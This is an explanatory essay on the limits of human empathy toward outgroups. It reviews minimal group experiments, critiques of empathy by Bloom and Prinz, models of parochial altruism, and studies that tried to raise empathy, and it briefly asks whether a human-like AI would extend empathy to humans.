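# The limits of human empathy toward outgroups and other species

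## Empathy, moral restraint and group boundaries

Empathy is feeling what one believes another person feels, as when someone flinches at another's burn or feels gloomy after an evening with a grieving friend. People tend to feel more empathy for friends than for strangers, for members of their own nation, ethnic group or team than for outsiders, and for some animals than for others. Psychologists use the term "intergroup empathy gap" for the difference between the empathy or concern that people show their own group and what they show other groups. The main disputes are over what causes the gap and whether anything can close it. These disputes involve the older question of how much feeling for others has to do with not hurting them.

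### Feeling, understanding and caring

Many researchers use "empathy" as a broad term. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology, uses it to cover emotional contagion, perspective taking and empathic concern. Fourie, Subramoney and Gobodo-Madikizela make nearly the same division in *A Less Attractive Feature of Empathy*. In the narrow sense, empathy is only the sharing of emotion. This sense is safer because the processes that the broad term covers can occur separately.

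A skilled torturer can understand his prisoner without caring about him. He works out which threat frightens the prisoner most and notices when the prisoner is about to break. This is perspective taking, which means working out what another thinks or feels, and he may be better at it than most kind people. He lacks empathic concern (also called compassion), which is caring about another's welfare and wanting it to improve. He may still have empathy, feeling some of the prisoner's fear but carrying on regardless, or he may feel nothing.

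In ordinary life, people often share a feeling without acting on it. The handbook chapter notes that people who are very sensitive to distress sometimes walk away from the sufferer, or help only to end their own discomfort. People can also feel concern without sharing the feeling, as when a calm surgeon badly wants the patient to live. Still, sharing distress seems to contribute to helping. Rats will free a trapped cage mate even when they get no company out of it, but when experimenters gave rats an anti-anxiety drug that blocked the spread of distress, the rats helped less.

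### Restraint without feeling

Moral restraint is holding back from harming others when harming them would bring some benefit, whatever the motive. A guard who despises his prisoners may refrain from beating them because regulations forbid it, because he fears prosecution, or out of habit, having only worked in prisons where guards don't hit people. He need not feel their pain, understand them or wish them well.

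Rules of this kind can also correct empathy. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* treats morality as a set of values, norms and practices that evolved to regulate selfishness and make cooperation easier. It argues that empathy sometimes interferes with morality by drawing people toward one visible victim and away from justice for all.

But moral rules can also stop at the group's boundary, so an outsider can lose their protection as well as people's sympathy. *Prejudice* (Brown, 1995) describes the anthropologist Max Gluckman's analysis of the Nuer, a people of the Sudan. Nuer marriage rules push people to marry well outside their own community, so most villages contain relatives by marriage from elsewhere. Their rules of war limit the weapons and violence that one tribe may use against another, but don't set these limits for fighting foreigners. *Us and Them* (Cikara,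 Bruneau and Saxe, 2011) points out something similar in modern conflicts, where the ordinary ban on harming people loosens and violence on behalf of one's own side becomes acceptable.

### Ingroups, outgroups and the moral circle

An ingroup is the people someone counts as their own, and an outgroup is a group outside it. Neither is fixed, since everyone belongs to many groups at once and the situation affects which ones matter. In one experiment that Brown recounts, boys and girls played games around a table, and each sex thought it had done better. In another version, the experimenter gave red pens to a mix of boys and girls and blue pens to the rest, and called the two groups Reds and Blues. The bias between boys and girls disappeared. Outside the laboratory, one division often dominates. Bangladeshi Muslims and Hindus rated people of their own religion warmly and people of the other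 religion much lower, even those who shared their nationality or language.

The moral circle is a wider idea, the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks worth weighing. A Norwegian may include Peruvians in the circle without counting them as her own people, and may include dogs but not herring. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. People also differ in how steeply their concern declines within the circle. Moral universalism means treating strangers much like one's own people, while communal morality means owing one's own people far more.

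People may respond to outsiders with indifference or with something worse, such as schadenfreude, which is pleasure at another's misfortune. Dehumanization is seeing or describing people as less than fully human, and it can be mild. After Hurricane Katrina, according to Cikara and colleagues, people who attributed less anguish and mourning to victims of another race were also less willing to volunteer for the relief effort. Parochial altruism combines personal sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to others, so someone can be kind within their group without being kind to outsiders.

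### The minimal group experiments

Until about 1970, the best-supported view was that it took a real conflict of interest to make an outgroup. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had set groups of boys against each other at holiday camps, in contests that one side had to lose, and the groups became hostile. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, looked for a baseline by removing everything that normally comes with a group. Tajfel, Billig and Bundy reported the results in 1971.

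A minimal group is one formed on an arbitrary basis to test the effect of membership alone. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* reports that the best-known version of the experiment used 48 boys aged 14 and 15 from one Bristol school. Each boy looked at pairs of abstract paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and said which he preferred. The experimenters then told him privately that he belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. They let him think his taste had decided this, but they had assigned the boys at random. He did not know who else was in his group, never met them as fellow members, and had no quarrel with the other group.

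Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payment choices. Every page offered a row of paired amounts for two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never award anything to himself. One page, as it looked to a boy in the Kandinsky group, had thirteen options, and these are six of them:

| To the Kandinsky boy (own group) | To the Klee boy (other group) | Total paid out | Own group's lead |
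|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | +5 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

Each step down the full list of thirteen choices takes one point from the boy's own group and two from the other. A boy who wants the experimenters to pay out as much as possible should choose 19 for his own group and 25 for the other, and so should a boy who cares only about how much his own group gets. Moving down the list improves only his group's score relative to the other group's. A boy who picks 8 and 3 gives his own groupmate 11 fewer points, and the two boys together 33 fewer, in order to turn a deficit of 6 into a lead of 5.

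The average choice was milder. Brown reports that it fell between 13/13 and 12/11, so the typical Kandinsky boy gave up 6 or 7 points that his own side could have had, and his side finished barely ahead. Favoritism is easier to see on a second page than in this result, which on its own looks close to fair. The total on that page was always 23, and a fair-minded boy could have chosen 12 and 11. Most boys favored their own group, and the average lay between 14/9 and 13/10. Across all the choices, Tajfel and colleagues found that the total paid out had no significant effect on the boys, their own group's profit had some effect, and the wish for the largest possible difference between the groups had the clearest effect.

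In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) report that in later versions of the experiment, participants still favored their own group when told openly that the groups had been assigned by chance. They also report that people were less generous overall when dividing money between two outgroup members than between two ingroup members, even though generosity would have cost the ingroup nothing. Fairness remained a strong influence on participants' choices throughout.

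Their explanation is social identity theory. People take part of their self-image from their groups and want that image to be good, so they want their groups to compare well with others. In the booklets the groups could differ only in money, so the boys used it to come out ahead. Critics replied that the boys had done what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner answered that few participants had guessed the hypothesis, and that those who had did not always act on it. They added that even if a mere hint about groups was enough, this did not explain why it prompted competition so much more easily than cooperation. Their reply is fair, but the boys may still have been following a norm they had learned about how to treat other teams.

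Two further doubts are more serious. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, observe that favoring one's group in money games may reflect beliefs about how its members will behave rather than greater care for their welfare. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, ask whether this favoritism requires groups at all. In seven experiments without groups, more than 1,400 people divided resources involving a single other person, who had made the same or a different estimate, preferred the same or a different painting, or merely got the same or a different result on a coin flip. The division was still unequal, and in three of the experiments participants allocated 43.1% more money to people who matched them than to people who differed. If that holds up, part of what Tajfel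 found may be a dislike of difference between individuals, with group loyalty adding to it.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, had 1,850 people choose between keeping more money and giving some up so that another player gained. Participants favored their ingroup in every country studied, and overall the odds of the generous choice were more than four times as high when the other player was on the participant's team. Participants had first competed against a member of the other team for a bonus, so these groups were not strictly minimal. The more generous people also discriminated more, which fits the idea of parochial altruism.

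None of these booklets and games measured empathy, since nobody in them suffered. Other studies link group membership to empathy. In one that Cikara and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned children to a "red" or a "blue" team, and the children showed more empathy for a rejected teammate than for a rejected child from the other team.

### Four kinds of measurement

The simplest method is self-report, in which researchers show people someone in trouble and ask them how they feel. The accuracy of the answers depends on whether people know their own feelings and are willing to admit them. Cikara and colleagues describe participants who watched a high-status stranger, such as an investment banker, sit in gum on a park bench. The participants said they felt neutral, but sensors on their cheeks detected a smile.

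Measuring brain activity does not rely on people to admit how much empathy they feel. Parts of the brain, notably the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, become more active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. If the activity is stronger for an ingroup face than for an outgroup face, researchers usually infer more empathy for the ingroup. This inference is loose because the two patterns of activity overlap only partly, and because researchers cannot tell from activity in these regions whether the watcher wants to help.

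Studies can test whether people will make a sacrifice to help someone. In one experiment, soccer fans could spare a rival fan some pain by taking half of his electric shocks themselves. Fourie and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of studies in which White participants helped Black and White people about equally overall, but favored White people when helping took considerable effort, time or risk. Help is an imperfect sign of concern, since people also help because they expect something back or think they ought to.

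The remaining measure, willingness to harm, comes closest to moral restraint. Researchers ask participants how likely they would be to hurt an outgroup member, or let participants impose a small penalty on one. Researchers cannot ethically test severe harm, so the evidence is about minor harms and stated intentions. Harming also differs in kind from not helping. Some minimal group studies found that people favor their own group less when handing out fines than when handing out money, perhaps because they still follow the rule against hurting people. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report in *Minimal Group Effect* that other studies found no such pattern.

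These measures can disagree because whether people help depends on more than how strongly they respond to pain. A person may respond weakly in the scanner but help out of duty, or respond strongly but not help because it is dangerous. Even measures of feeling and belonging can disagree. In one study that Fourie and colleagues discuss, experimenters assigned people of different races to arbitrary teams. Participants reported loyalties that matched their teams, but their brain responses to others' pain differed by race. In other cases the measures agree. The soccer fans whose reward regions responded most to a rival's pain were the least willing to take shocks for him. The size of the empathy gap a study finds therefore depends partly on the measure it uses.

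### The question about AI

People sometimes argue that a human-like AI would be merciful because humans feel empathy. The idea has some appeal now that the best-known AI systems are language models, which are first trained on large amounts of mostly human-written text. But humans empathize far more with some beings than with others, so the argument depends on whether a human-like AI's empathy would extend to humans.

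## The view that empathy is narrow by nature

Some critics think that empathy favors insiders because of the way it works, so urging people to empathize more would do little for outsiders. Two essays titled *Against Empathy* make this case, one by the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) and one by the psychologist Paul Bloom (2014), who later expanded his into a book. Both use the word in the narrow sense, and neither objects to kindness. In Guernica's interview *the trouble with empathy*, Bloom said that some people use "empathy" for everything good, including compassion and love, and that he is for all of those things. In an article that the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy quotes, he also accepts that parents should feel empathy for their children. He objects to using empathy to guide moral decisions, especially decisions about strangers.

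### The spotlight argument

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. People share the feelings of particular individuals, and he thinks they can't do this with more than one or two at a time. For example, a health official might have to choose between funding treatment for a boy she has met who has a rare disease and buying mosquito nets for a distant district. She can feel some of the boy's fear, but not the fear of the children who will catch malaria without the nets, because nobody knows yet which children they will be.

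People empathize most easily with those who are nearby and similar to them, and studies of the brain's response to other people's pain suggest the same. Jesse Prinz quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a shared character, country or language makes sympathy easier. Prinz suspects that charm matters too, so that sweet children get help before difficult teenagers who need it more.

Empathy is also insensitive to the number of people affected. The official feels the same for the boy, and equally little for the children the nets would save, whether there are five of them or fifty. *Against Empathy*, The American Scholar's review of Bloom's book, gives the example of a baby fallen down a well, who is easier to feel for than the billions of people climate change will harm.

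Lastly, feeling a victim's pain can make people cruel to whoever caused it. If a nurse's mistake made the boy worse, the official may want a harsher punishment than the mistake deserves. Prinz cites mock-jury research in which jurors gave harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional, although tearful victims are not always more badly injured. Bloom extends the point to whole peoples. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, quote him as calling empathy for those close to us "a powerful force for war and atrocity toward others." If he is right, empathy not only excludes outsiders but also gives people a motive to attack them. This step is less secure than the others, though, because mock sentencing is very different from war.

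### Whether morality needs empathy

A defender of empathy could accept all this and reply that people without empathy would have no morality at all. Hume held something like this view. He thought people approve or disapprove of actions because they share the feelings of those affected. Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgments are emotional but thinks they involve different emotions. Someone who sees a pickpocket at work gets angry at the thief, even though the victim hasn't noticed and has no distress to share. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it hurts.

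Prinz also thinks children can learn right from wrong without empathy. When a child hits another child, her parents shout at her or send her to her room. She fears losing their love, and later copies their anger when she sees someone else hitting. The usual counterexample is the psychopath, who lacks both empathy and a conscience. But Prinz points out that psychopaths also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so punishment would teach them little even if empathy played no part in moral learning.

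Prinz is less convincing when he says that empathy barely motivates people. He cites findings that it increases helping only when helping requires little sacrifice, as when someone gives a homeless person loose change but wouldn't buy him lunch. But in experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, participants led to empathize with a peer were willing to take electric shocks in the peer's place. Prinz answers that guilt or the expectation of feeling good may have motivated them. Persson and Savulescu object that his complaint about favoritism assumes that empathy does motivate people, since otherwise it could not lead them to favor anyone. Bloom avoids this problem because he thinks empathy does motivate people, often to do the wrong thing.

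### The waiting-list experiment

Critics of empathy most readily cite one of Batson's own experiments. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson (1995) reports two studies in which participants made a decision that affected several people's welfare. In one study, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for help, and could move her ahead of other children into a group that would get help immediately. Before the decision, the researchers led only some participants to empathize with her.

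Participants whom the researchers had not led to feel empathy tended to follow the fair procedure, while the others were significantly more likely to favor Sheri. Prinz adds that the children Sheri moved ahead of were in greater need. Those who showed favoritism in these studies still agreed that it was less fair and less moral than treating everyone alike. Apparently empathy had not changed their idea of fairness, but they acted against that idea.

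This is good evidence that attention to one person can override justice, but weaker evidence about group bias, because nothing marked the other children as outsiders. Participants favored the child whom the experimenters had made vivid to them, and that child could in principle have been foreign.

There is also some doubt about which feeling the study tested. In a companion essay, *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011), Prinz notes that Batson defines empathy as an emotional response to another person's welfare, and suggests that "concern" would be a better name. Batson's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), lists sympathy, compassion and tenderness as examples of what he studies. So the experiment may have revealed a bias in compassion, which Bloom wants people to rely on instead of empathy.

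### Identified and statistical victims

Other experiments compare an identifiable victim with victims who appear only as statistics. The identification can be very slight. In *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), participants decided whether to compensate people who lost money. They learned no personal details about the losers, but were more willing to compensate them if the losers had already been chosen at random than if they were about to be chosen.

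Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether thinking harder would make donors more consistent. In field experiments, they taught some people that donors tend to give more to an identified victim than to statistical victims, or primed them to notice this difference. These people then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell.

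Later results have been bad for this line of research:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Feeley's pooled analysis (2016) | 41 effects from 22 experiments | Correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping |
| Largest study singled out from that analysis | 12,802 participants | Correlation of 0.004 |
| Maier and colleagues' reanalysis of the same studies | The same experiments | Correlation of 0.002, with signs of publication bias |
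| Majumder and colleagues' replication of a related 2005 experiment | 2,003 participants | No evidence that an identified single victim attracted more help |

The first three results come from a signed peer review by the psychologist Gilad Feldman. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so even the original 0.05 was small. Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the 2007 study itself. FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, with identification explaining essentially none of the variation in responses. The last result in the table comes from *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). Feldman took part in both replications, so replications by other groups would be useful, but the pooled analysis covers other people's experiments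 and points in the same direction.

Critics of empathy should therefore not rely on the claim that donors prefer a victim with a name and a face. Bloom's broader point, that empathy is insensitive to numbers, could still be right. A donor who gives the same amount to help one child as to help a thousand shows no preference for the one, but she still ignores how many need help.

### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

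Experiments like these can't tell us why people would be built this way. Persson and Savulescu suggest an evolutionary reason. Early humans who felt for relatives and proven partners, and not for strangers who might be treacherous, would have helped their own tribe compete for resources. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, worked out a mathematical version of a similar idea, in which kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders spread together. Their model contains no feelings, only behavior that passes from parents to children, with four types of agent:

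| Type | Pays to benefit own group | Attitude to other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Friendly | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Friendly | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | Hostile | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | Hostile | Yes |

Altruism on its own is a losing strategy. In the standard version of the model, an altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so she loses about 0.009 by contributing, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, each member comes out 0.01 ahead, but a member who stops contributing does better still. Agents with higher payoffs have more children, so altruists gradually disappear.

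Hostility without altruism is also a disadvantage. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, up to a total of 0.026. Parochial agents gain nothing from these meetings. They also make hostile meetings more likely, and in those nobody receives the gains from peace. Parochial agents who aren't altruists won't risk their lives in a fight, so their hostility gives their group no military advantage.

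When the two traits occur together, groups with many parochial altruists can conquer groups with few. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), a companion document, gives the simulation's rules. Suppose parochial altruists make up 70% of one group and 40% of another, and the two have a hostile meeting. The chance of war equals the difference, 30%. If there is a war, the stronger group has a 65% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If one group loses, each of its surviving members, fighter or not, has a 75% chance of being killed, and the winners' children take the places of the dead.

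In the model, a parochial altruist would usually leave more descendants by switching to another type, even after accounting for the greater risk that its group would then lose a war. The type survives because evenly matched groups avoid war. Wars therefore tend to pit groups with many parochial altruists against groups with fewer, so the spoils each one helps win go disproportionately to other parochial altruists.

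Choi and Bowles simulated 20 such groups for 50,000 generations, starting with only tolerant non-altruists and letting mutation introduce the other traits. A quarter of each group migrated every generation. The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of the agents were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful one, only 4% of agents were parochial altruists, 24% of meetings were hostile, and most agents were tolerant but selfish. Switches between the two conditions were rare but could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The population never settled into being both generous and tolerant, so the model gives little support to the idea that universal kindness comes naturally.

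Choi and Bowles's model assumes a plausible level of killing. In its warlike condition, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate they cite for early humans. But the model shows only that altruism toward one's own group and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together. Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found the hypothetical genes in their model, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders.

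Other researchers doubt the biological explanation. Rusch (2014) warns in *The evolutionary interplay of intergroup conflict and altruism in humans* that the assumptions about war in such models may build in direct benefits for fighters and close kinship within groups, either of which could explain self-sacrifice more simply. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions rival explanations of human cooperation that don't rely on war, such as the need to raise children or find food together. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic reading implausible. A cultural reading, in which people's preferences shift over a lifetime or a few generations, remains possible.

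Böhm and colleagues tested that reading in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by how participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how they divided it between an insider and an outsider. Among 193 German soccer fans and 425 American Democrats and Republicans, both traits helped predict who would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense, as the model assumes.

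The model's predictions about conflict were less accurate. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people living near hostile neighbors were more generous to their own group than people living farther away, but no more parochial. Americans were slightly more parochial toward groups with which they saw more conflict, but no more altruistic. The model gives each agent a single attitude to all outsiders, so it can't explain why the same person's parochialism varied with the outgroup. The most common pattern, in 43% of the measurements, was to be generous and to treat insiders and outsiders about equally. But the sums of money were small, and nearly all the Nyangatom favored their own people over a hostile group.

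### Rational compassion

Bloom proposes instead that people work out what would do the most good, motivated by compassion. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes him describing compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others." He would also have them use intelligence, self-control and a sense of justice. The health official would still want the boy to get well, but would also count the children the nets could save and might decide to buy the nets.

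Prinz proposes a similar remedy but gives anger a larger role. He wants people to set empathy aside when weighing the costs and benefits of aid, and to cultivate outrage at injustice and joy in helping. He also sees some use for concern. Empathy with an addict enjoying a drug might lead someone to share the pleasure, whereas concern would lead them to worry about the addict.

One complaint is that Bloom wins his argument by defining empathy too narrowly. Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) remarks that, despite his title, he isn't really against it. That is a fair criticism of the title, but his argument about a narrow kind of empathy can still be correct. The bigger problem is that much of the evidence isn't about that kind. In *Empathy and its discontents*, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) point out that when people give more to one victim than to many, researchers have found a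 drop in compassion, in both participants' reports and their bodily responses. They also complain that Bloom defines compassion differently from one work to another. Together with the doubt about Batson's study, this leaves Bloom with little evidence that compassion would be fairer.

Persson and Savulescu agree that compassion is biased too. People feel more of it for those they know and for single individuals than for anonymous crowds. They suggest this is because compassion draws its motive from empathy. If so, Bloom is right that the bias comes from empathy, but he can't drop empathy and keep compassion.

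Prinz admits that anger and guilt are stronger toward things close by, but argues that they respond to kinds of action, such as theft or genocide, and so can extend to victims whom nobody can picture. Empathy can't, in his view, because it ties one individual to another. He suspects that reliance on empathy explains why people fail to get angry about distant atrocities. But anger at a kind of action can also favor one's own group. Choi and Bowles describe an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone for being ungenerous to a member of the punisher's language group. They punished offenders from another language group more heavily than offenders from their own for the same offense.

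Calculation can also be biased. Västfjäll and colleagues note that people may prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300, because they weigh the proportion instead of the number. The researchers also attribute some favoritism toward fellow citizens to a belief about whom one is responsible for, which a person can hold without strong emotion.

The hardest question for Bloom is what would make a purely rational person care. Understanding others isn't enough, as the example of the skilled torturer shows, and Persson and Savulescu find no clear account in Bloom of what should replace empathy. The 2007 donation study seemed to illustrate the problem, since reflection made people less generous to one victim without making them more generous to the rest. That result is now in doubt because the replication did not find the preference that reflection was supposed to correct. The philosophical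 point doesn't depend on the study, however, since someone can calculate correctly which charity saves the most lives and still give nothing.

Persson and Savulescu would keep empathy and have reason direct it. They think that empathizing with someone in pain means imagining his pain, not literally having it, and that people can imagine things on purpose. A person who hears that he will be in agony next year may hardly react, but he can make himself picture it and then start looking for ways to prevent it. He can do the same for a stranger, or picture one member of a large group and remind himself that the others suffer just as much. Persson and Savulescu expect this deliberate empathy for strangers to stay weaker than the spontaneous kind. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, also defends a role for regulated empathy in moral judgment, and Law, Syropoulos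 and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, reject the choice between reasoning and empathy. The view that people choose whom to empathize with implies that they steer their empathy in everyday life, which is a separate question.

Västfjäll and colleagues put more faith in laws, policies and institutions that turn brief feelings into lasting help. Their example is the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy, lying dead on a Turkish beach. Pictures like that can prompt people to set up monthly donations, which may continue long after the feeling has worn off and go to refugees the donors have never seen.

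## The view that people choose whom to empathize with

Paul Bloom thinks empathy is narrow because of how it works. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues in *Empathy Is a Moral Force* that the limits of empathy often reflect people's motives rather than their capacities, and that motivating people to empathize can overcome those limits. If he is right, the intergroup empathy gap could shrink when people's motives change. But evidence that people steer their own empathy doesn't yet show that others can get them to extend it to outsiders.

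### Motives for and against empathy

In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), Zaki starts from a puzzle. Empathy often looks like a reflex. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and adults copy a facial expression within a fraction of a second, without noticing. Yet people also lose empathy easily. Doctors' brains respond less than usual to pictures of needles going into someone, and the difference appears about a tenth of a second after the picture does. Zaki's answer is that people have motives to feel empathy and motives to avoid it, which can take effect before the feeling starts and without the person's knowledge. He uses "empathy" broadly and applies the idea to perspective taking as well as shared feeling. He lists six motives, which these invented examples illustrate:

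| Motive | Effect on empathy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding distress | Less | A commuter doesn't want an injured stranger to spoil her morning |
| Avoiding costs | Less | A shopper expects a request for money |
| Competing | Less | A boxer can't afford to feel his opponent's pain |
| Sharing pleasure | More | A wedding guest enjoys the couple's happiness |
| Belonging | More | A newcomer pays close attention to her neighbors' moods |
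| Looking good | More | A man on a first date wants to seem kind |

People can act on these motives by avoiding the situation. In one study that Zaki describes, a researcher set up an unattended charity table on a busy university walkway. Passersby kept farther away when the table displayed a picture of a suffering child than when the child looked healthy. In another, people avoided an emotional description of a disadvantaged person if they knew they would later have a chance to donate.

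Someone who can't avoid the situation can focus on something else or reinterpret what he sees. He can decide that the sufferer is exaggerating, brought the trouble on himself or deserves it. In a 1966 experiment, observers who expected to go on watching a person receive electric shocks thought worse of that person than observers who expected the shocks to stop. When groups compete, people can also decide that the other side's suffering is good, and feel schadenfreude instead of empathy.

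Much of this evidence is indirect. A soccer fan who feels little for an injured rival may be suppressing his empathy, or he may not have felt any in the first place. Asking him won't settle the matter if his motives can be unconscious. Zaki acknowledges that the evidence is also uneven. Thirty or more findings support some combinations of motive and method, while researchers have hardly studied others, such as seeking out happy people to share their happiness.

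A motive may also be hard to change. Zaki suggests that evolution gave people the goal of empathizing with their own group and not with outsiders, much as Persson and Savulescu suggest that it shaped empathy itself. If both are right, calling the limit a motive explains the gap in empathy differently but doesn't make it easier to close.

### The empathy selection task

In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) devised a task in which people repeatedly choose whether to empathize. A participant picks one of two decks of cards on a screen, and a photograph of a child refugee appears. If she picked the empathy deck, she has to try to feel what the child is feeling and write a sentence about those feelings. If she picked the other deck, she has to stay detached and write a sentence about the child's age and gender. She can't submit either sentence until ten seconds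 have passed, so avoiding empathy saves little time. She makes this choice 40 times, and nobody asks her to help or give money. At the end she rates how demanding and how unpleasant each deck was, and how well she did at it.

Someone with no preference would pick the empathy deck half the time. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people picked it 35.53% of the time, though individuals varied widely. The odds of picking it also fell by about 2% with each new choice.

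People may have avoided the empathy deck because a child's age is easier to describe than a child's feelings. To test this, Cameron and colleagues ran a version in which both decks required three words for an emotion, but only the empathy deck also asked people to share it. Participants still chose empathy only 41% of the time. They avoided sharing the feelings of smiling strangers about as often as those of angry or sad ones, so protecting themselves from sadness can't be the only reason. In another version, both decks asked for empathy, one for three seconds and the other for ten, and people picked the longer option 38% of the time.

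Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. In a series of hypothetical choices, the average participant wanted an extra 39 cents to empathize instead of staying detached. But confidence mattered more than effort, and people who thought they were bad at empathizing were especially likely to avoid it. In two of the studies, the researchers told some participants that they were better than 95% of people at the empathy task but only average at the detached one. This group neither avoided nor preferred empathy, choosing it 48% of the time in one study and 51% in the other. Participants who were told the reverse chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

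This is better evidence of choice than the earlier studies, and it concerns empathy in the narrow sense. But a photograph alone gives people little to empathize with. In a supplementary study that used short descriptions of good and bad events, participants preferred empathy to detachment.

Later studies have also raised doubts about effort as the explanation. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026) compared people with injuries to a brain region involved in emotion with 24 healthy volunteers. The healthy volunteers rated the empathy deck as harder work, but those who found it hardest were not clearly less likely to choose it. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a similar study of a different brain region, also reports no correlation between effort and choice. The samples were small, so the studies could have missed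 a modest link. Belonging may also affect the choice. According to *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction*, lonely people chose the empathy deck more often than others did. They did not rate it as easier, but they felt more support from the people in the pictures.

The bigger difficulty is that a general dislike of effort doesn't explain why people favor their own group. It could do so only if empathizing with outsiders took more effort, or seemed to. Researchers who tested this expected participants to avoid empathy more than usual when the other person belonged to a stigmatized group, but in four studies participants did not.

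### Lessons in empathy

If motives limit empathy, changing them should extend it. In *Building Empathy through Motivation-Based Interventions* (2021), Weisz, Ong and colleagues tested this with 292 first-year students at Stanford. Some students learned that empathy grows with effort, some that their fellow students value it, and some both. A comparison group learned that intelligence can grow. Over three sessions of about an hour each, every student wrote letters of advice to supposed high school pupils and recorded a speech, on the theory that people come to believe what they tell others.

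Eight weeks later, the students who had learned about empathy were better than the comparison group at judging other people's positive emotions, and said they had made more friends. They were no better at judging negative emotions, and the lessons had no effect on how they responded to other groups. Judging emotions accurately is closer to perspective taking than to empathy, so even the positive results do not clearly show that the students shared other people's feelings more.

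Yossi Hasson and colleagues reported a much quicker method in 2022. They reasoned that people who believe empathy is limited save it for their own group. Participants who read a few sentences describing empathy as unlimited then reported more empathy for outsiders than participants who read that it was limited. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.42 standard deviations in one study. A text this short could reach millions of people, so the result was worth checking.

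### Five attempts to raise empathy quickly

In *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025) report five studies with 4,776 Americans. They preregistered their predictions and planned analyses for all five studies before collecting the data.

Each participant read one short text and, in most of the studies, answered a question about it. Tagesson and colleagues took two of the texts from Hasson. The "unlimited" text said that people can feel empathy toward a large number of others, and its readers answered how many people in distress they could empathize with, on a scale up to 300. The "limited" text said the opposite, and its scale stopped at 3. A "malleable" text said that people can become more empathic by trying, and a "normative" text said that communities value empathy and that empathic people are well liked.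 One study also included a text combining the malleable and normative messages. A control group read about the risks of investing in stocks.

Participants then read about people in need and rated how much sympathy, empathy and compassion they felt, so the scores mix empathy with concern. In the first four studies they could also give away some or all of a £1 bonus.

| Study | Participants | People in need | Effects compared with the investment text |
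|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 745 Black and White Americans | A poor man of another race | "Limited" lowered empathy |
| 2 | 745 Black and White Americans | A poor man of the reader's own race | No change in empathy; "limited" lowered donations |
| 3 | 1,056 Americans | Four Syrian refugees | No change in empathy; "normative" raised donations |
| 4 | 1,236 Americans | Four legal migrants with milder stories | "Limited" and the combined text lowered empathy |
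| 5 | 994 Democratic and Republican voters | One struggling family from each party | "Limited" lowered empathy, most clearly for the reader's own party |

None of the other texts made people report more empathy than the investment text did. In the first study, the average answer to a single question about empathy was 5.50 out of 7 after the investment text, 5.47 after the "unlimited" text and 5.07 after the "limited" one. The third study used Hasson's own refugee stories. Scores were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden an increase. Tagesson and colleagues therefore made the stories less moving for the fourth study, but they still found no increase.

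Readers of the "unlimited" text generally came to believe more strongly that empathy has no limit, but they didn't feel more empathy. The "malleable" and "normative" texts failed to change the beliefs they targeted, so those results provide little evidence about whether such beliefs affect empathy.

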